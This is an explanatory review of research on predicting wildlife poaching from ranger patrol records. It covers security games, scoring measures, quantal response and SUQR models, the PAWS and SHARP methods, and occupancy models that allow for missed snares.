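# Predicting poachers from ranger records: quantal response, Bayesian networks, decision trees and Gaussian processes

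## Security games, ranger records and how predictions are scored

Poaching prediction means forecasting where people will hunt illegally inside a park or reserve, so that rangers can patrol there. In the parks that the research covers, poachers usually use snares, which are loops of wire hidden in grass or undergrowth to catch whatever walks into them. Rangers look for snares on foot or by motorbike, remove the ones they find and record their locations. There are never enough rangers; Perrault, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *AI for Social Impact*, mention that 60 rangers at one time patrolled Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda, which covers almost 4,000 square kilometres.

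Most of the prediction models come from a network of researchers around Milind Tambe, first at the University of Southern California and later at Harvard, working with the Uganda Wildlife Authority and two conservation charities, the Wildlife Conservation Society and WWF. Their joint project is called Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS). In *Generative AI Against Poaching*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025) trace its models from a 2014 behavioural model through Bayesian networks, decision trees and Gaussian processes to their own generative model. This line of research began with a game theory problem about airports.

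### The game

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other sees it before responding. In a Stackelberg security game, the leader is a defender with more targets than patrols. An attacker could exploit a fixed schedule by attacking an unguarded target, so the defender commits to a random plan that covers each target *i* with probability cᵢ. These probabilities add up to at most the number of patrols. The attacker knows the probabilities, perhaps from weeks of watching, but does not know where the patrols will be on a given day.

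Each target carries four payoffs. If the attacker strikes an unguarded target, the attacker gets a reward Rᵃ and the defender a penalty Pᵈ. If a patrol is there, the attacker gets a penalty Pᵃ and the defender a reward Rᵈ. De Nittis and Trovò (2018), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games*, give the expected utilities of an attack on target *i* as

Uᵃ(i) = cᵢ Pᵃ(i) + (1 − cᵢ) Rᵃ(i)

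Uᵈ(i) = cᵢ Rᵈ(i) + (1 − cᵢ) Pᵈ(i)

Suppose there are two terminals and one patrol. The attacker gains 8 from a successful attack on terminal A and 4 from one on terminal B, and loses 2 if an attack on either fails. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains. If the patrol always stands at A, the attacker goes to B and gains 4. If the patrol chooses by a fair coin flip, the defender does a little better, since the attacker then prefers A and expects to gain 3. The best plan covers A with probability 0.625 and B with probability 0.375, which gives the attacker an expected gain of 1.75 at either terminal. A Stackelberg equilibrium is a plan that does best for the defender against an attacker who always picks the target with the highest expected gain.

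Perrault and colleagues date the first deployment to 2007, at Los Angeles airport. The targets were the terminals, and airport safety experts supplied the payoffs, which were ultimately based on lives at risk. The US air marshals and the Coast Guard later adopted similar systems.

The airport game fits parks badly, as De Nittis and Trovò explain. Parks face many attackers who return repeatedly, so a game with a single attack leaves out most of what happens. Poachers also put little time into each attack and generally do not watch patrols at length beforehand. This makes the airport game's perfectly calculating attacker implausible and bounded rationality, meaning choice that tends towards better options without always picking the best, more important. Frequent attacks also provide more data. Rangers in Murchison Falls remove more than a thousand snares a year, whereas attacks on airports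 are so rare that the Los Angeles system was hard to evaluate. Researchers call the version of the game with many attackers and repeated attacks a green security game.

No safety expert can state what one square of savanna is worth to a poacher, so the models estimate the payoffs from past behaviour. The first models used quantal response, a rule under which the probability of choosing an option rises smoothly with its value. Later ones dropped explicit utilities and learned the probability of attack directly. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) plans patrols using a game in which every square of the park has its own potential poacher and the rangers score 1 for each attack they detect. To calculate the defender's utility, the game multiplies the probability that a poacher attacks a square by the probability that rangers detect the attack if there is one, then adds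 up the results for all squares. The game's usefulness therefore depends largely on how well those two probabilities can be estimated from ranger records.

### From a patrol to a row in a table

The records are stored in SMART, the Spatial Monitoring and Reporting Tool, a database developed by a consortium of conservation organisations. In 2019 more than 800 protected areas in 55 countries used it. It stored and managed patrol data but had no forecasting, which the PAWS researchers wanted to add.

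A ranger on patrol carries a GPS device and records the animals, people, campsites, cut trees, cartridges, snares and carcasses the team finds. Each entry includes the location, date, time, patrol leader's name and means of transport. Xu and colleagues turn these entries into a table. They divide the park into 1 km by 1 km cells and time into three-month periods, which is roughly how often rangers make new patrol plans. They connect successive GPS points to reconstruct each patrol's path, then calculate patrol effort as the total kilometres patrolled in each cell during each period. They add landscape data, such as slope, forest cover, animal density and the distances to rivers, roads, villages and patrol posts. For each period, they label a cell 1 if rangers found any sign of poaching there and 0 if they did not.

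One row might describe a gently sloping cell, 2 km from a river and 6 km from the nearest post, where rangers walked 1.5 km last quarter and then walked 3 km and found a snare this quarter. The row includes last quarter's effort because patrols may deter poachers. The effort figures are rough because the devices typically log a point only every half hour, and a slow search can't be distinguished from a rest break in the data.

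Other papers divide the records differently. Kong and colleagues use months instead of quarters and keep each visit to a cell separate. Kar, Ford and colleagues, in *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching*, give each cell a single label for all the training years, which is positive if rangers ever found anything there in that time. Because "positive" means different things in different papers, their scores are not comparable.

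The records have gaps and biases however they are divided. Many cells have no patrols. Gholami, Mc Carthy and colleagues (2018) estimate in *Adversary models account for imperfect crime data* that rangers patrol only about 60% of the protected areas in a given year. The patrolled part is not a random sample, because rangers choose where to go.

Rangers also miss snares. A find is reliable, but "nothing found" may mean either that there was no snare or that nobody saw it, and the less the rangers walked, the weaker the evidence that there was none. Xu and colleagues show that the share of rows recording a find rises with patrol effort. This is what one would expect if short patrols overlook things, though rangers may also walk more where they expect to find something.

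Positives are also rare, but their frequency varies a great deal among the three parks where most of the tests took place, as Xu and colleagues' counts from six years of records show.

| Park | Cells | Rows | Rows with poaching signs | Positive share | Average patrol effort (km per cell) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen Elizabeth, Uganda | 2,522 | 19,864 | 937 | 4.7% | 2.08 |
| Murchison Falls, Uganda | 4,613 | 18,254 | 2,602 | 14.3% | 1.75 |
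| Srepok, Cambodia | 3,750 | 43,269 | 155 | 0.36% | 3.96 |

(At one point in their text the positive share for Srepok appears as 3.6%. The counts give a tenth of that.)

A full table for Queen Elizabeth, with every cell in each of 24 quarters, would have 60,528 rows. The actual table has a third of that number, and the one for Murchison Falls has only a sixth of the rows in its own full table. The missing rows are presumably cells that no patrol crossed in that quarter. Srepok, in Cambodia, has the highest patrol effort and by far the fewest finds. Its rangers travel by motorbike, so they cover more distance but see less of what they pass, and a kilometre of patrol effort there involves less searching than a kilometre in Uganda.

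### Scoring a prediction

A historical test trains a model on earlier years of records and compares its predictions with a later year. Xu and colleagues use three years to predict the fourth, arguing that new rangers, changing prices and logging make older records less useful for prediction. In a field test, researchers use the predictions to choose areas, send rangers there and count what the rangers find.

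To illustrate the measures, suppose a park has 1,000 cells, and rangers patrol all of them in one quarter. Poachers have set snares in 80 cells. The rangers find snares in 50 of these and miss them in the other 30, so 5% of the rows are positive, about the same share as in Queen Elizabeth. A model has sorted the cells into three bands of risk.

| Predicted risk | Cells | Snares found | Nothing found | Snares present but missed |
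|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 30 | 70 | 18 |
| Medium | 300 | 15 | 285 | 9 |
| Low | 600 | 5 | 595 | 3 |

The last column counts cells that are already in the "nothing found" column. Nobody in the park can see it.

If the high band counts as a prediction of attack and everything else as a prediction of no attack, the model's accuracy, the share of cells it classifies correctly, is 91%: 30 correct predictions of attack and 880 of no attack. A model that predicts no poaching anywhere classifies 950 cells correctly and scores higher, at 95%, even though rangers could never use it to find a snare. Kar and colleagues raise this objection to earlier work on poaching that reported only accuracy.

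Precision is the share of flagged cells where rangers made a find, here 30 of 100, or 30%. Recall is the share of finds that the model flagged, here 30 of 50, or 60%. Flagging more cells usually raises recall and lowers precision. Many of the papers also report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.40 here.

These scores assume that cells labelled 0 had no snares. But in 18 of the 70 cells counted as false alarms in the high band, the rangers missed a snare. Counting those 18 predictions as correct raises the model's precision from 30% to 48%.

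The Lee-Liu score, written as L&L in the papers, is meant to avoid this problem. It divides the square of recall by the share of cells that the model flags. For the invented park, the score is 0.6² ÷ 0.1, or 3.6. A model that predicts attacks everywhere has perfect recall but flags every cell, so it scores 1. Tossing a coin for each cell scores about 0.5. The score does not use the count of false alarms, so the 18 missed snares do not affect it. True recall is 48 of 80, still 60%, so the score stays at 3.6.

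That result depends on the example's simplifying assumption that rangers miss the same proportion of snares in every band. If they miss a larger proportion in places the model rates as low risk, because they walk less there, recall calculated from the snares they find will overstate the model's true recall.

The highest possible Lee-Liu score depends on the share of cells that are positive. A perfect model of the invented park would flag exactly the 50 positive cells and score 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20. At the positive shares in the table of parks, the maximum is about 21 in Queen Elizabeth and 7 in Murchison Falls, so a score of 3.6 would be middling in Queen Elizabeth and good in Murchison Falls. Gholami and colleagues also report "L&L %", which appears to be the score as a percentage of this maximum.

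The measures so far need a cut-off between alarm and no alarm, but AUC does not. It is the chance that the model ranks a random positive row above a random negative row, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Counting ties within a band as half, the invented model has an AUC of 0.84. That seems too high for a model with seven false alarms in every ten, but AUC compares the 70 false alarms with all 950 negatives, and they make up only about 7% of those.

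AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, is a stricter measure. It averages precision as the cut-off drops, weighting each value by the recall it adds. Precision is 30% for the high band alone, 11% for the high and medium bands together, and 5% for the whole park, which gives an AUPR of about 0.22. Guessing would score about 0.05, the share of positives in the test, so an AUPR means little unless that share is known.

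Field tests mostly use finds per kilometre, which is poaching signs divided by the kilometres that rangers patrolled. Ecologists call this catch per unit effort. If rangers walk 2 km in every cell of the invented park and record one sign in each positive cell, the high band yields 0.15 finds per kilometre and the low band 0.004. Xu and colleagues divide by the number of cells instead. The choice matters when rangers walk further in some bands than in others, because extra walking raises the finds per cell even if the model has no skill.

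### Attacks, finds and relative risk

The papers use "poaching", "attacks", "threat" and "risk" for three different prediction questions: where poachers attack, where rangers will find signs of attacks, and which areas are riskier than others.

A model of attacks and a model of finds can rank the same two cells in opposite orders and both be correct. In a thicket, for example, the chance of an attack might be 0.5 and the chance that rangers notice it 0.2, while in open grassland near a patrol post the chances might be 0.2 and 0.9. Poachers are more likely to attack in the thicket, but rangers are more likely to find something on the grassland, with probability 0.18 against 0.10. The forecast of finds also changes with the patrol plan, because rangers detect more when they walk more, whereas today's patrols don't change where snares were set last quarter.

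Judging relative risk requires only a ranking, which is all that AUC measures. Halving all of a model's probabilities, for example, would leave its AUC unchanged. A ranking may be enough to decide where to send a patrol, provided one knows whether it is based on the likelihood of an attack or the likelihood that rangers will find one.

Kar and colleagues use the Lee-Liu score for their predictions of attacks and AUPR for their predictions of what rangers will observe, where a 0 correctly records that rangers observed nothing. However, they label a cell "attackable" if rangers once found something there. Xu and colleagues describe their model as one of relative poaching risk, but it computes the probability that poachers attack a cell and rangers detect the attack. Kong and colleagues aim to forecast the true risk, but since nobody observed the true state, they score the model on whether rangers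 found anything in a cell that month. A good historical score is therefore evidence about what rangers find, given how much they happened to patrol. Inferring where the poachers were requires a further assumption about what the rangers missed.

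## Quantal response models, from laboratory games to the first poaching model

The first models of poachers came from online games in which researchers set the payoffs and patrol probabilities and recorded every attack. These models are based on a rule for how people make mistakes.

### Quantal response

People sometimes pick the second-best option, especially when it is nearly as good as the best. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that people choose each option with a probability proportional to a positive score for that option, so the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. In the 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden developed an exponential version of the rule for choices such as how to travel to work. In McFadden's account, people maximise their utility, but their choices look partly random because the researcher cannot observe all of it. Richard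 McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey brought the idea into game theory in 1995 with quantal response equilibrium, in which every player makes errors of this kind and allows for the other players' errors.

In a security game only the attacker errs, because a computer works out the defender's plan. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2011), in *Improving Resource Allocation Strategy against Human Adversaries in Security Games*, give the probability that the attacker picks target *i* as

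qᵢ = exp(λ Uᵃ(i)) ÷ Σⱼ exp(λ Uᵃ(j))

where Uᵃ(i) is the attacker's expected utility and the sum runs over all targets. The number λ measures precision. At λ = 0 the attacker picks every target with equal probability. As λ approaches infinity the attacker always picks the best one, which brings back perfect rationality. In between, an error becomes rarer the more it costs.

In a hypothetical park with three cells, rangers cover cell A with probability 0.6, B with 0.3 and C with 0.1. A successful snare is worth 8 in A, 5 in B and 3 in C, and a caught poacher loses 2 in any cell. The poacher's expected utilities are 2.0, 2.9 and 2.5, so a perfectly rational poacher always goes to B. With λ at 0.76, the value Yang and colleagues estimated from an earlier experiment, the poacher goes to A about 22% of the time, to B 45% and to C 33%. At λ = 5, the figures are 1%, 87% and 12%.

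To compare this rule with other rules, the researchers built a game modelled on Los Angeles airport. Players saw eight gates and knew that guards stood behind three of them. For each gate they could read the reward, the penalty and the probability of a guard, and they chose one gate to open. Forty people each played 35 versions of the game, which combined seven sets of payoffs with five defence plans. They started with $8 and won or lost 10 cents a point. Players saw no results until the end, which limited how much they could learn from earlier games.

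The main alternative was prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of choice under risk. It assumes that people maximise a distorted version of expected utility, in which they overrate small probabilities, underrate large ones, and feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain. The plan based on quantal response earned the defender significantly more than the plan based on prospect theory on all seven sets of payoffs. It also earned more than the plan for a perfectly rational attacker on all seven, significantly so on five. When Yang and colleagues allowed the prospect theory attacker small errors, most of the gap closed, with quantal response clearly better on three sets and roughly equal on four.

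The weaker plans left some gates almost unguarded because no sensible attacker would choose them, but some players did. On one set of payoffs, about 30% of players chose such a gate against COBRA, an older method that prepares only for choices close to the best. Quantal response assumes that every target has some chance of being attacked, so a plan based on it leaves fewer gates almost unguarded.

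In *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013) repeated the comparison on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. At least 80 people played each version, and data from a separate group of 80 gave a new estimate of λ, 0.55. Quantal response and perfect rationality both failed to predict the chosen gate 67% of the time. Their error rates were identical because both models rank gates by expected utility and so have the same top choice. Random guessing among eight gates would be wrong 87.5% of the time. Quantal response was better at predicting how choices spread over the gates. The distance between predicted and actual shares was 0.22, against 0.76 for perfect rationality and 0.81 for prospect theory with standard settings. This measure heavily penalises the other two models because they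 predict that everyone will choose the same gate, but a patrol planner needs to know the spread.

### A weighted sum in place of expected utility

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, kept the random choice and dropped expected utility. They supposed that attackers add up a target's coverage, reward and penalty, giving each a weight:

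SU(i) = w₁cᵢ + w₂Rᵃ(i) + w₃Pᵃ(i)

Subjective utility quantal response (SUQR) replaces Uᵃ in the quantal response formula with this subjective utility and fixes λ at 1, because the weights already set the scale. Dehghani Abbasi, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games*, point out that SUQR is mathematically the same as conditional logit, a standard model of choice in economics.

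SUQR's weighted sum looks odd as a theory of rational choice. Expected utility multiplies the chance of capture by the penalty, so patrols deter more where the penalty is larger. In SUQR, ten extra percentage points of coverage change subjective utility by the same amount everywhere. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people may rely on simple rules of thumb, and they cite older psychological research in which weighted sums predicted well.

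In the three-cell park, suppose the weights are −8 on coverage, 0.6 on reward and 0.3 on penalty. For cell A, the subjective utility is −8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 8 + 0.3 × (−2), or −0.6. Its exponential is 0.55. Dividing this by 3.04, the sum of the exponentials for the three cells, gives an attack probability of 0.18. The table also shows what happens if the rangers move some of their coverage from A to C.

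| | Cell A | Cell B | Cell C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Coverage, first plan | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Subjective utility | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Exponential | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.49 |
| Attack probability | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Coverage, second plan | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Subjective utility | 1.0 | 0.0 | −1.2 |
| Exponential | 2.72 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Attack probability | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

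Shifting 0.2 of coverage reverses the order of the cells. Whether the rangers should make this change depends on their aim. They would intercept 37% of attacks instead of 26%, because poachers would crowd into a cell with fairly good coverage. But if the park loses as much from each successful snare as the poacher gains, the average loss per attack would rise from 3.1 to 4.3, because A has the most valuable animals. A patrol planner that uses SUQR searches for the plan that does best on the measure the rangers choose.

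### Fitting the weights

Researchers choose the weights by maximum likelihood, which means looking for the values that make the observed choices most probable. If Nᵢ of N attackers chose target *i*, the quantity to maximise is

log L = Σᵢ Nᵢ SU(i) − N log Σⱼ exp(SU(j))

This function is concave, so hill-climbing software cannot get stuck at a lower local maximum. At the function's maximum, the average coverage, reward and penalty of the targets that people attacked equal the averages that the model predicts for attacks.

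The data may still leave the weights undetermined. In the three-cell park the penalty is −2 everywhere, so it adds the same amount to every cell and cancels out, and no number of attacks could reveal its weight. Coverage under the first plan is a worse problem because it rises exactly in step with reward, with each reward equal to 2 plus 10 times the coverage. As a result, a poacher who fears rangers and wants animals, with weights of −8 on coverage and 0.6 on reward, has the same attack probabilities under that plan as one who seeks out rangers and avoids animals, with weights of +2 and −0.4. Attacks under the second plan would distinguish the two, because coverage there follows reward less closely. Real rangers also tend to patrol where they expect animals and poachers, so their records can have the same problem.

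### SUQR against a method without an attacker model

Nguyen and colleagues fitted their weights to the choices of 33 people in ten games and got −9.85 for coverage, 0.37 for reward and 0.15 for penalty. They then used a chi-squared test on 100 other sets of payoffs to check whether people's choices differed from the predictions by more than chance. The choices were consistent with SUQR on 51% of the sets and with ordinary quantal response on 8%. Adding the defender's payoffs to the sum lowered SUQR's figure to 44%. Some of the gap between the two models may come from the data, since the SUQR weights were fitted to the same series of experiments as the test, while ordinary quantal response kept an older λ of 0.76.

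It was unclear whether the defender needs a model of the attacker at all, because a method called MATCH, which uses none, had recently beaten plans based on quantal response. If an attacker's choice is one point worse than the best available, MATCH limits the defender's resulting loss to β points, with β normally set to 1. Nguyen and colleagues compared MATCH with SUQR on 22 sets of payoffs, as part of experiments in which 547 people played 11,102 games. The table shows on how many sets each plan earned the defender significantly more than the other.

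| Players and game | SUQR plan better | No clear difference | MATCH better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, old weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, new weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The experts were 27 current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. They played somewhat more rationally than the online workers, with an estimated λ of 0.91 compared with 0.77. Against them, the SUQR plan still earned more than the plan for a perfectly rational attacker on all 22 sets, and the difference was significant on 19. Planners still assume a perfectly rational attacker, perhaps because this keeps difficult calculations manageable. *Improving Community-Participated Patrol for Anti-Poaching* (2025), for example, plans joint patrols by rangers and local people against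 a poacher who always makes the best response.

The weighted sum seems to have contributed more to SUQR's success than its model of random choice. When the researchers gave MATCH the same sum and tuned β, SUQR's lead shrank to five sets against three. The weights also did not transfer well between games. With 24 targets, the fitted weight on coverage went from −9.85 to −15.29, and the defender did noticeably better with the new weights (last two rows of the table). If the weights change when the same kind of player faces more targets, there is little reason to expect them to fit poachers in Uganda.

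### The first PAWS model

*Adaptive Resource Allocation for Wildlife Protection against Illegal Poachers* (Yang, Ford and colleagues, 2014) presents the first PAWS model, which is based on SUQR and was built for Queen Elizabeth National Park. A poacher's reward in a cell is its animal density minus the cost of travelling there, and the penalty is a fine plus the travel cost. Rangers follow one randomized plan for a period such as a month. The model assumes that poachers learn the plan's probabilities perfectly, respond independently and consider only the current period. A new round begins when the rangers change their plan.

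Earlier work had used a single set of weights for all attackers. To see how much people differ, Yang and colleagues returned to data from about 760 players, each of whom had played 25 to 30 laboratory games, and fitted separate weights for each player. With these weights, the model assigned a typical choice 1.7 times the probability it did with the shared weights. Each of the three weights followed roughly a bell curve across the players. PAWS therefore treats each poacher's weights as a draw from a three-dimensional normal distribution, and it must estimate the averages of the weights, how much they vary and how they vary together.

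Rangers supply two kinds of evidence for this. Usually they find a snare with nobody near it, which makes the attack anonymous. Sometimes they arrest a poacher who confesses to having set particular snares, and those attacks are identified. A series of choices by one person can reveal that person's weights, but confessions are rare. A single anonymous snare cannot pin down three weights, though many such snares show where poachers as a whole go. The learning procedure, PAWS-Learn, combines the two:

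1. It fits weights to each captured poacher's confessed attacks and calculates the normal distribution that best describes those poachers.
2. It draws a sample of imaginary poachers from that distribution and works out where each would attack under the patrol plan.
3. It gives some of the imaginary poachers more importance and others less until their combined attacks match the anonymous finds as closely as possible. A limit on each adjustment keeps the result near the original distribution.

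A second procedure, PAWS-Adapt, calculates the best patrol plan against these reweighted poachers. The rangers follow the plan for a round, add the new finds and confessions to the data, and repeat the process.

Both kinds of evidence behind PAWS-Learn are weak. Yang and colleagues assume that captured poachers confess everything and are typical of all poachers, although careless ones may be easier to catch. They also assume, in a footnote, that the anonymous finds have nearly the same distribution as the actual attacks. The method depends heavily on this second assumption, because its third step adjusts the model to whatever the rangers happened to find.

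The evaluation used only computer simulations. One set had 20 targets and 5 patrols, with 50 recorded attacks and 3 captures per round. PAWS-Learn approached the best possible plan faster than methods that learned only from confessions or only from anonymous finds, and it converged faster with three captures per round than with one. Another simulation used a real area of Queen Elizabeth park, 64 square kilometres of grassland with lakes and roads, or about 2.5% of the park's cells. The plans soon concentrated on the lakes, where most of the simulated animals were.

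The simulated poachers chose their targets by SUQR, with weights drawn from the distribution the researchers had found in the laboratory. The simulations therefore tested whether PAWS-Learn could recover the model that the simulated poachers followed, using finds that were complete by design. They could not show whether real poachers follow SUQR.

Field trials were due to start in March 2014. Kar and colleagues note in *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching* that early PAWS fieldwork focused on generating randomised patrols based on risk, not on predicting attacks. Rangers who walk such a route can discover that it is impractical, and they may find snares along it. These finds provide little evidence about the behavioural model unless somebody also compares them with finds in places the model rated as safe.

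### Repeated games and SHARP

Kar, Fang and colleagues (2015) ran a closer test in *A Game of Thrones*, using a laboratory game in which online players set a snare for a hippopotamus on a map of 25 cells guarded by nine rangers. Players could see the coverage, reward and penalty for each cell. The same people played five rounds over about two weeks, each time facing a new patrol plan based on the group's earlier choices. Each group started with 42 to 49 people, and an average of 38 played all five rounds, helped by reminders and a bonus for finishing. Players earned $7.60 on average.

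In the first round there were no data to learn from, so every group faced the Maximin plan, which makes the defender's worst outcome as good as possible. The researchers then fitted SUQR to 48 players' choices from that round. These players had mostly chosen cells with low to moderate coverage, but the fitted weights were +2.876 on coverage and −0.186 on reward, which would imply that they preferred cells with more rangers and fewer animals. Such a result would also lead to bad patrols, because Kar, Fang and colleagues prove that with a positive weight on coverage the calculated best plan has no randomness, which would leave some cells permanently unguarded.

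They attributed the problem to the way people perceive probabilities, and replaced coverage *p* in the sum with

f(p) = δp^γ ÷ (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

With δ = 2.2 and γ = 2.4, values from one of their examples, a coverage of 0.25 counts as 0.14 and a coverage of 0.6 as 0.85. The fitted curves had this S shape in every round they plotted. Players treated lightly patrolled cells as safer than they were, and heavily patrolled cells as more dangerous. This reverses the distortion in prospect theory. Dehghani Abbasi and colleagues found the same reversal in a different game, in which players collected stars at metro stations while two officers patrolled. When the model included the curve, the weight on coverage became negative.

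The Maximin plan may also have contributed to the strange weights. It gives more coverage to cells with more animals, so coverage and reward rose together in the first round, much as they do under the first plan for the three-cell park. There, too, a positive weight on coverage and a negative weight on reward fit the attacks well. If so, a curved response to probability could improve the fit without fully explaining the weights.

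Players' past results also affected their choices. After a success, 75% chose a cell with similar features, such as coverage and animal density, in the next round, while 52% did so after a failure. The researchers' own model, SHARP, includes this effect. After each round, it scores each type of cell by subtracting failures from successes and dividing by the number of attempts, which gives a score from −1 to 1. It then averages the scores over all rounds so far to get an attractiveness A. SHARP multiplies the terms that draw poachers to a cell by 1 + dA and the terms that deter them by 1 − dA.

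The factor *d* expresses how far to trust the data, and rises from a quarter after the first round to 1 after the fourth. In the researchers' example, the subjective utility of a cell where every attempt had succeeded rises from about −0.3 to about 0.8 after one round, which triples the odds of players choosing it over a cell whose utility stays the same. For types of cell that players have not yet seen, SHARP uses scores from the five most similar types. The counts pool everyone's attempts, so SHARP represents the memory of a group, in which one player's success makes a cell more attractive to all.

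In the second round, every plan except SHARP's earned the defender significantly less than repeating Maximin. On one map, the defender averaged −5.26 using SUQR with the probability curve, −0.18 using Maximin and −0.10 using SHARP. SHARP's advantage over Maximin was very small in that round, while the other models did worse because they relied too heavily on a small amount of data. SUQR's running total took all five rounds to overtake Maximin's on one map and did not catch up on another. Early losses matter in a park because a round may last months and later gains cannot bring back animals already killed.

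Kar, Fang and colleagues tested the version of SUQR that gives different attackers different weights, which they identify as the basis of PAWS, on two maps. It performed worst overall on both. They describe it as fitting a separate set of weights to each attack, so the test may have left out the confessions that PAWS-Learn uses to make its estimates more stable. If it did, the model had the most freedom and the least information per attacker.

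### How much data would be enough

Two theoretical papers from 2016 are about how many attacks a defender must observe to learn an attacker's behaviour. Arunesh Sinha, Debarun Kar and Milind Tambe use PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. A PAC result gives a number of examples that is enough to keep the error below a chosen size with a chosen probability. SUQR has an advantage here because it has only three weights, however many cells the park contains. Observing four times as many attacks roughly halves the error in each weight, as in most statistical fits, provided that coverage, reward and penalty vary independently enough for their effects to be told apart.

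Nika Haghtalab, Fei Fang and colleagues allow every target to have its own relation between coverage and appeal. In the simplest case, as De Nittis and Trovò describe it, the utility of target *t* is a linear function of its coverage cₜ, wₜcₜ + bₜ, and attackers choose by quantal response. The defender then needs to observe attacks under only three patrol plans, each for long enough to measure every target's share of the attacks.

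The number three follows from counting unknowns. Under a given plan, the logarithm of the ratio between the attack shares of target *t* and the last target, *n*, is

wₜcₜ + bₜ − wₙcₙ

where bₙ is set to zero because only differences in utility affect choices. With *n* targets there are 2n − 1 unknown numbers. Each plan supplies n − 1 equations, so two plans supply 2n − 2, which is one too few. Three plans are enough if coverage differs sufficiently from one to the next.

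In a real park, the shares are hard to measure. Suppose poachers spread their attacks evenly over the 2,522 cells of Queen Elizabeth. To estimate each cell's share with a standard error of 10%, rangers would have to record about 100 attacks per cell, or a quarter of a million in all, under each of the three plans. Their six years of records contain 937 rows with signs of poaching. The theory also requires every target to receive some minimum share of the attacks. In Srepok, the 155 rows with signs of poaching can come from at most 155 of the 3,750 cells, so rangers found nothing in at least 96% of them. With so few finds, a model has to share weights between cells, as SUQR does, even though the shared weights may be wrong for some of them.

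Ranger records also depart from the theory in other ways. Haghtalab and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the coverage and does not adapt to past results, but the players in the hippopotamus game did adapt. The theory also assumes a defender who holds each plan fixed and knows its exact probabilities. Ranger records show where the rangers walked, which is one outcome of whatever plan they had, and nobody knows what the poachers believed about that plan.

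Missed snares do the most direct harm. Suppose rangers in the three-cell park follow the first plan and find a snare only if they cover its cell. Poachers make 18% of their attacks in A, 33% in B and 49% in C. But the rangers find 60% of the snares in A and only 10% of those in C, so their records show 42% of attacks in A, 39% in B and 19% in C, and the cell that poachers attack most appears to be the safest. If a researcher fits SUQR to these records, even with the correct weight on reward, the estimated weight on coverage is about −4.7 instead of −8, and patrols seem to deter poachers much less than they do. More records of the same kind would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it. Kar and colleagues report that SUQR was later outperformed by CAPTURE, a model that estimates the chance of an attack and the chance of finding it separately.

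## The ecologists' model of Queen Elizabeth park and experiments on missed snares

Before ecologists studied missed snares, they had faced the same problem in animal surveys. A surveyor who hears no frogs at a pond cannot tell whether frogs are absent or just quiet. In 2002 Darryl MacKenzie and colleagues published a method, now called occupancy modelling, for estimating how many sites a species occupies when surveyors sometimes miss it. Ecologists later applied this method to ranger records.

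### Separating presence from detection

An occupancy model has two unknowns: ψ, the probability that a cell holds snares, and *p*, the probability that a patrol finds them if they are there. If ψ is 0.3, *p* is 0.4 and rangers visit each of 1,000 cells once, they find snares in 120. They would find the same number if 60% of cells held snares and *p* were 0.2, or if 12% held snares and rangers never missed any, so one visit per cell is not enough to distinguish these cases.

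A second visit lets us estimate *p*, the chance that rangers find snares in a cell that holds them. Rangers find snares again in 48 of the 120 cells where they found them the first time, or 40%. Those cells certainly hold snares, so 40% is an estimate of *p*, and dividing the first visit's 12% by 0.4 recovers the true 30%. Over the two visits, rangers find signs in 192 cells, or 19%. Of the 808 cells where rangers found nothing on either visit, 108 still hold snares, so such a cell has a 13% chance of holding one.

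Researchers fit the model by maximum likelihood or with Bayesian methods, and both start from the probability of each cell's record. If *p* can differ between visits, a cell where every visit *j* found nothing has probability

(1 − ψ) + ψ Πⱼ (1 − pⱼ)

because either it has no snares or every visit missed them. A cell with at least one find must hold snares, so its probability is ψ times pⱼ for each visit with a find and 1 − pⱼ for each visit without one. Both ψ and *p* can depend on features such as slope or patrol effort.

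The method assumes that a cell's state stays the same between visits and that one visit's success does not affect the next. Rangers can violate the first assumption by removing the snares they find. If the second patrol then finds nothing because no snares are left, the model counts this as a miss and underestimates the probability of detection.

### Thirteen years of patrols

In *Spatio-temporal trends of illegal activities*, Critchlow, Plumptre and colleagues (2015) applied occupancy models to 5,867 patrols in and around Queen Elizabeth between September 1999 and October 2012, using 500 m by 500 m cells and one-year periods. To fill the half-hour gaps between recorded positions, they spread each patrol's effort over the routes it had probably taken.

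The ecologists' model has three parts. The first relates the probability of illegal activity to plant growth, wetness, slope, habitat, animal density, travel cost from villages, and distance to roads and rivers. The second allows for similarities between neighbouring cells that those features do not explain. The third uses the effort estimates to let the probability of detection vary by place and time. The model is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each estimate. It is also hierarchical, meaning that it treats what rangers find as dependent on the actual level of illegal activity, which is not observed directly.

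Critchlow and colleagues fitted separate models to six kinds of activity. They then compared the trends with those from two simpler methods, counting records and dividing the count by patrol effort.

| Activity | Records | Trend in raw counts | Trend in finds per unit of effort | Trend in occupancy model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encroachment, mostly cattle herding | 1,570 | Up | None clear | Up |
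| Fishing | 443 | Up | None clear | None clear |
| Commercial plant use, such as timber | 260 | Up | Up | None clear |
| Other plant use, such as thatching grass | 605 | Up | None clear | Up |
| Commercial poaching of large animals | 241 | Up | None clear | None clear |
| Other poaching, typically with snares | 1,589 | Up | Down | None clear |

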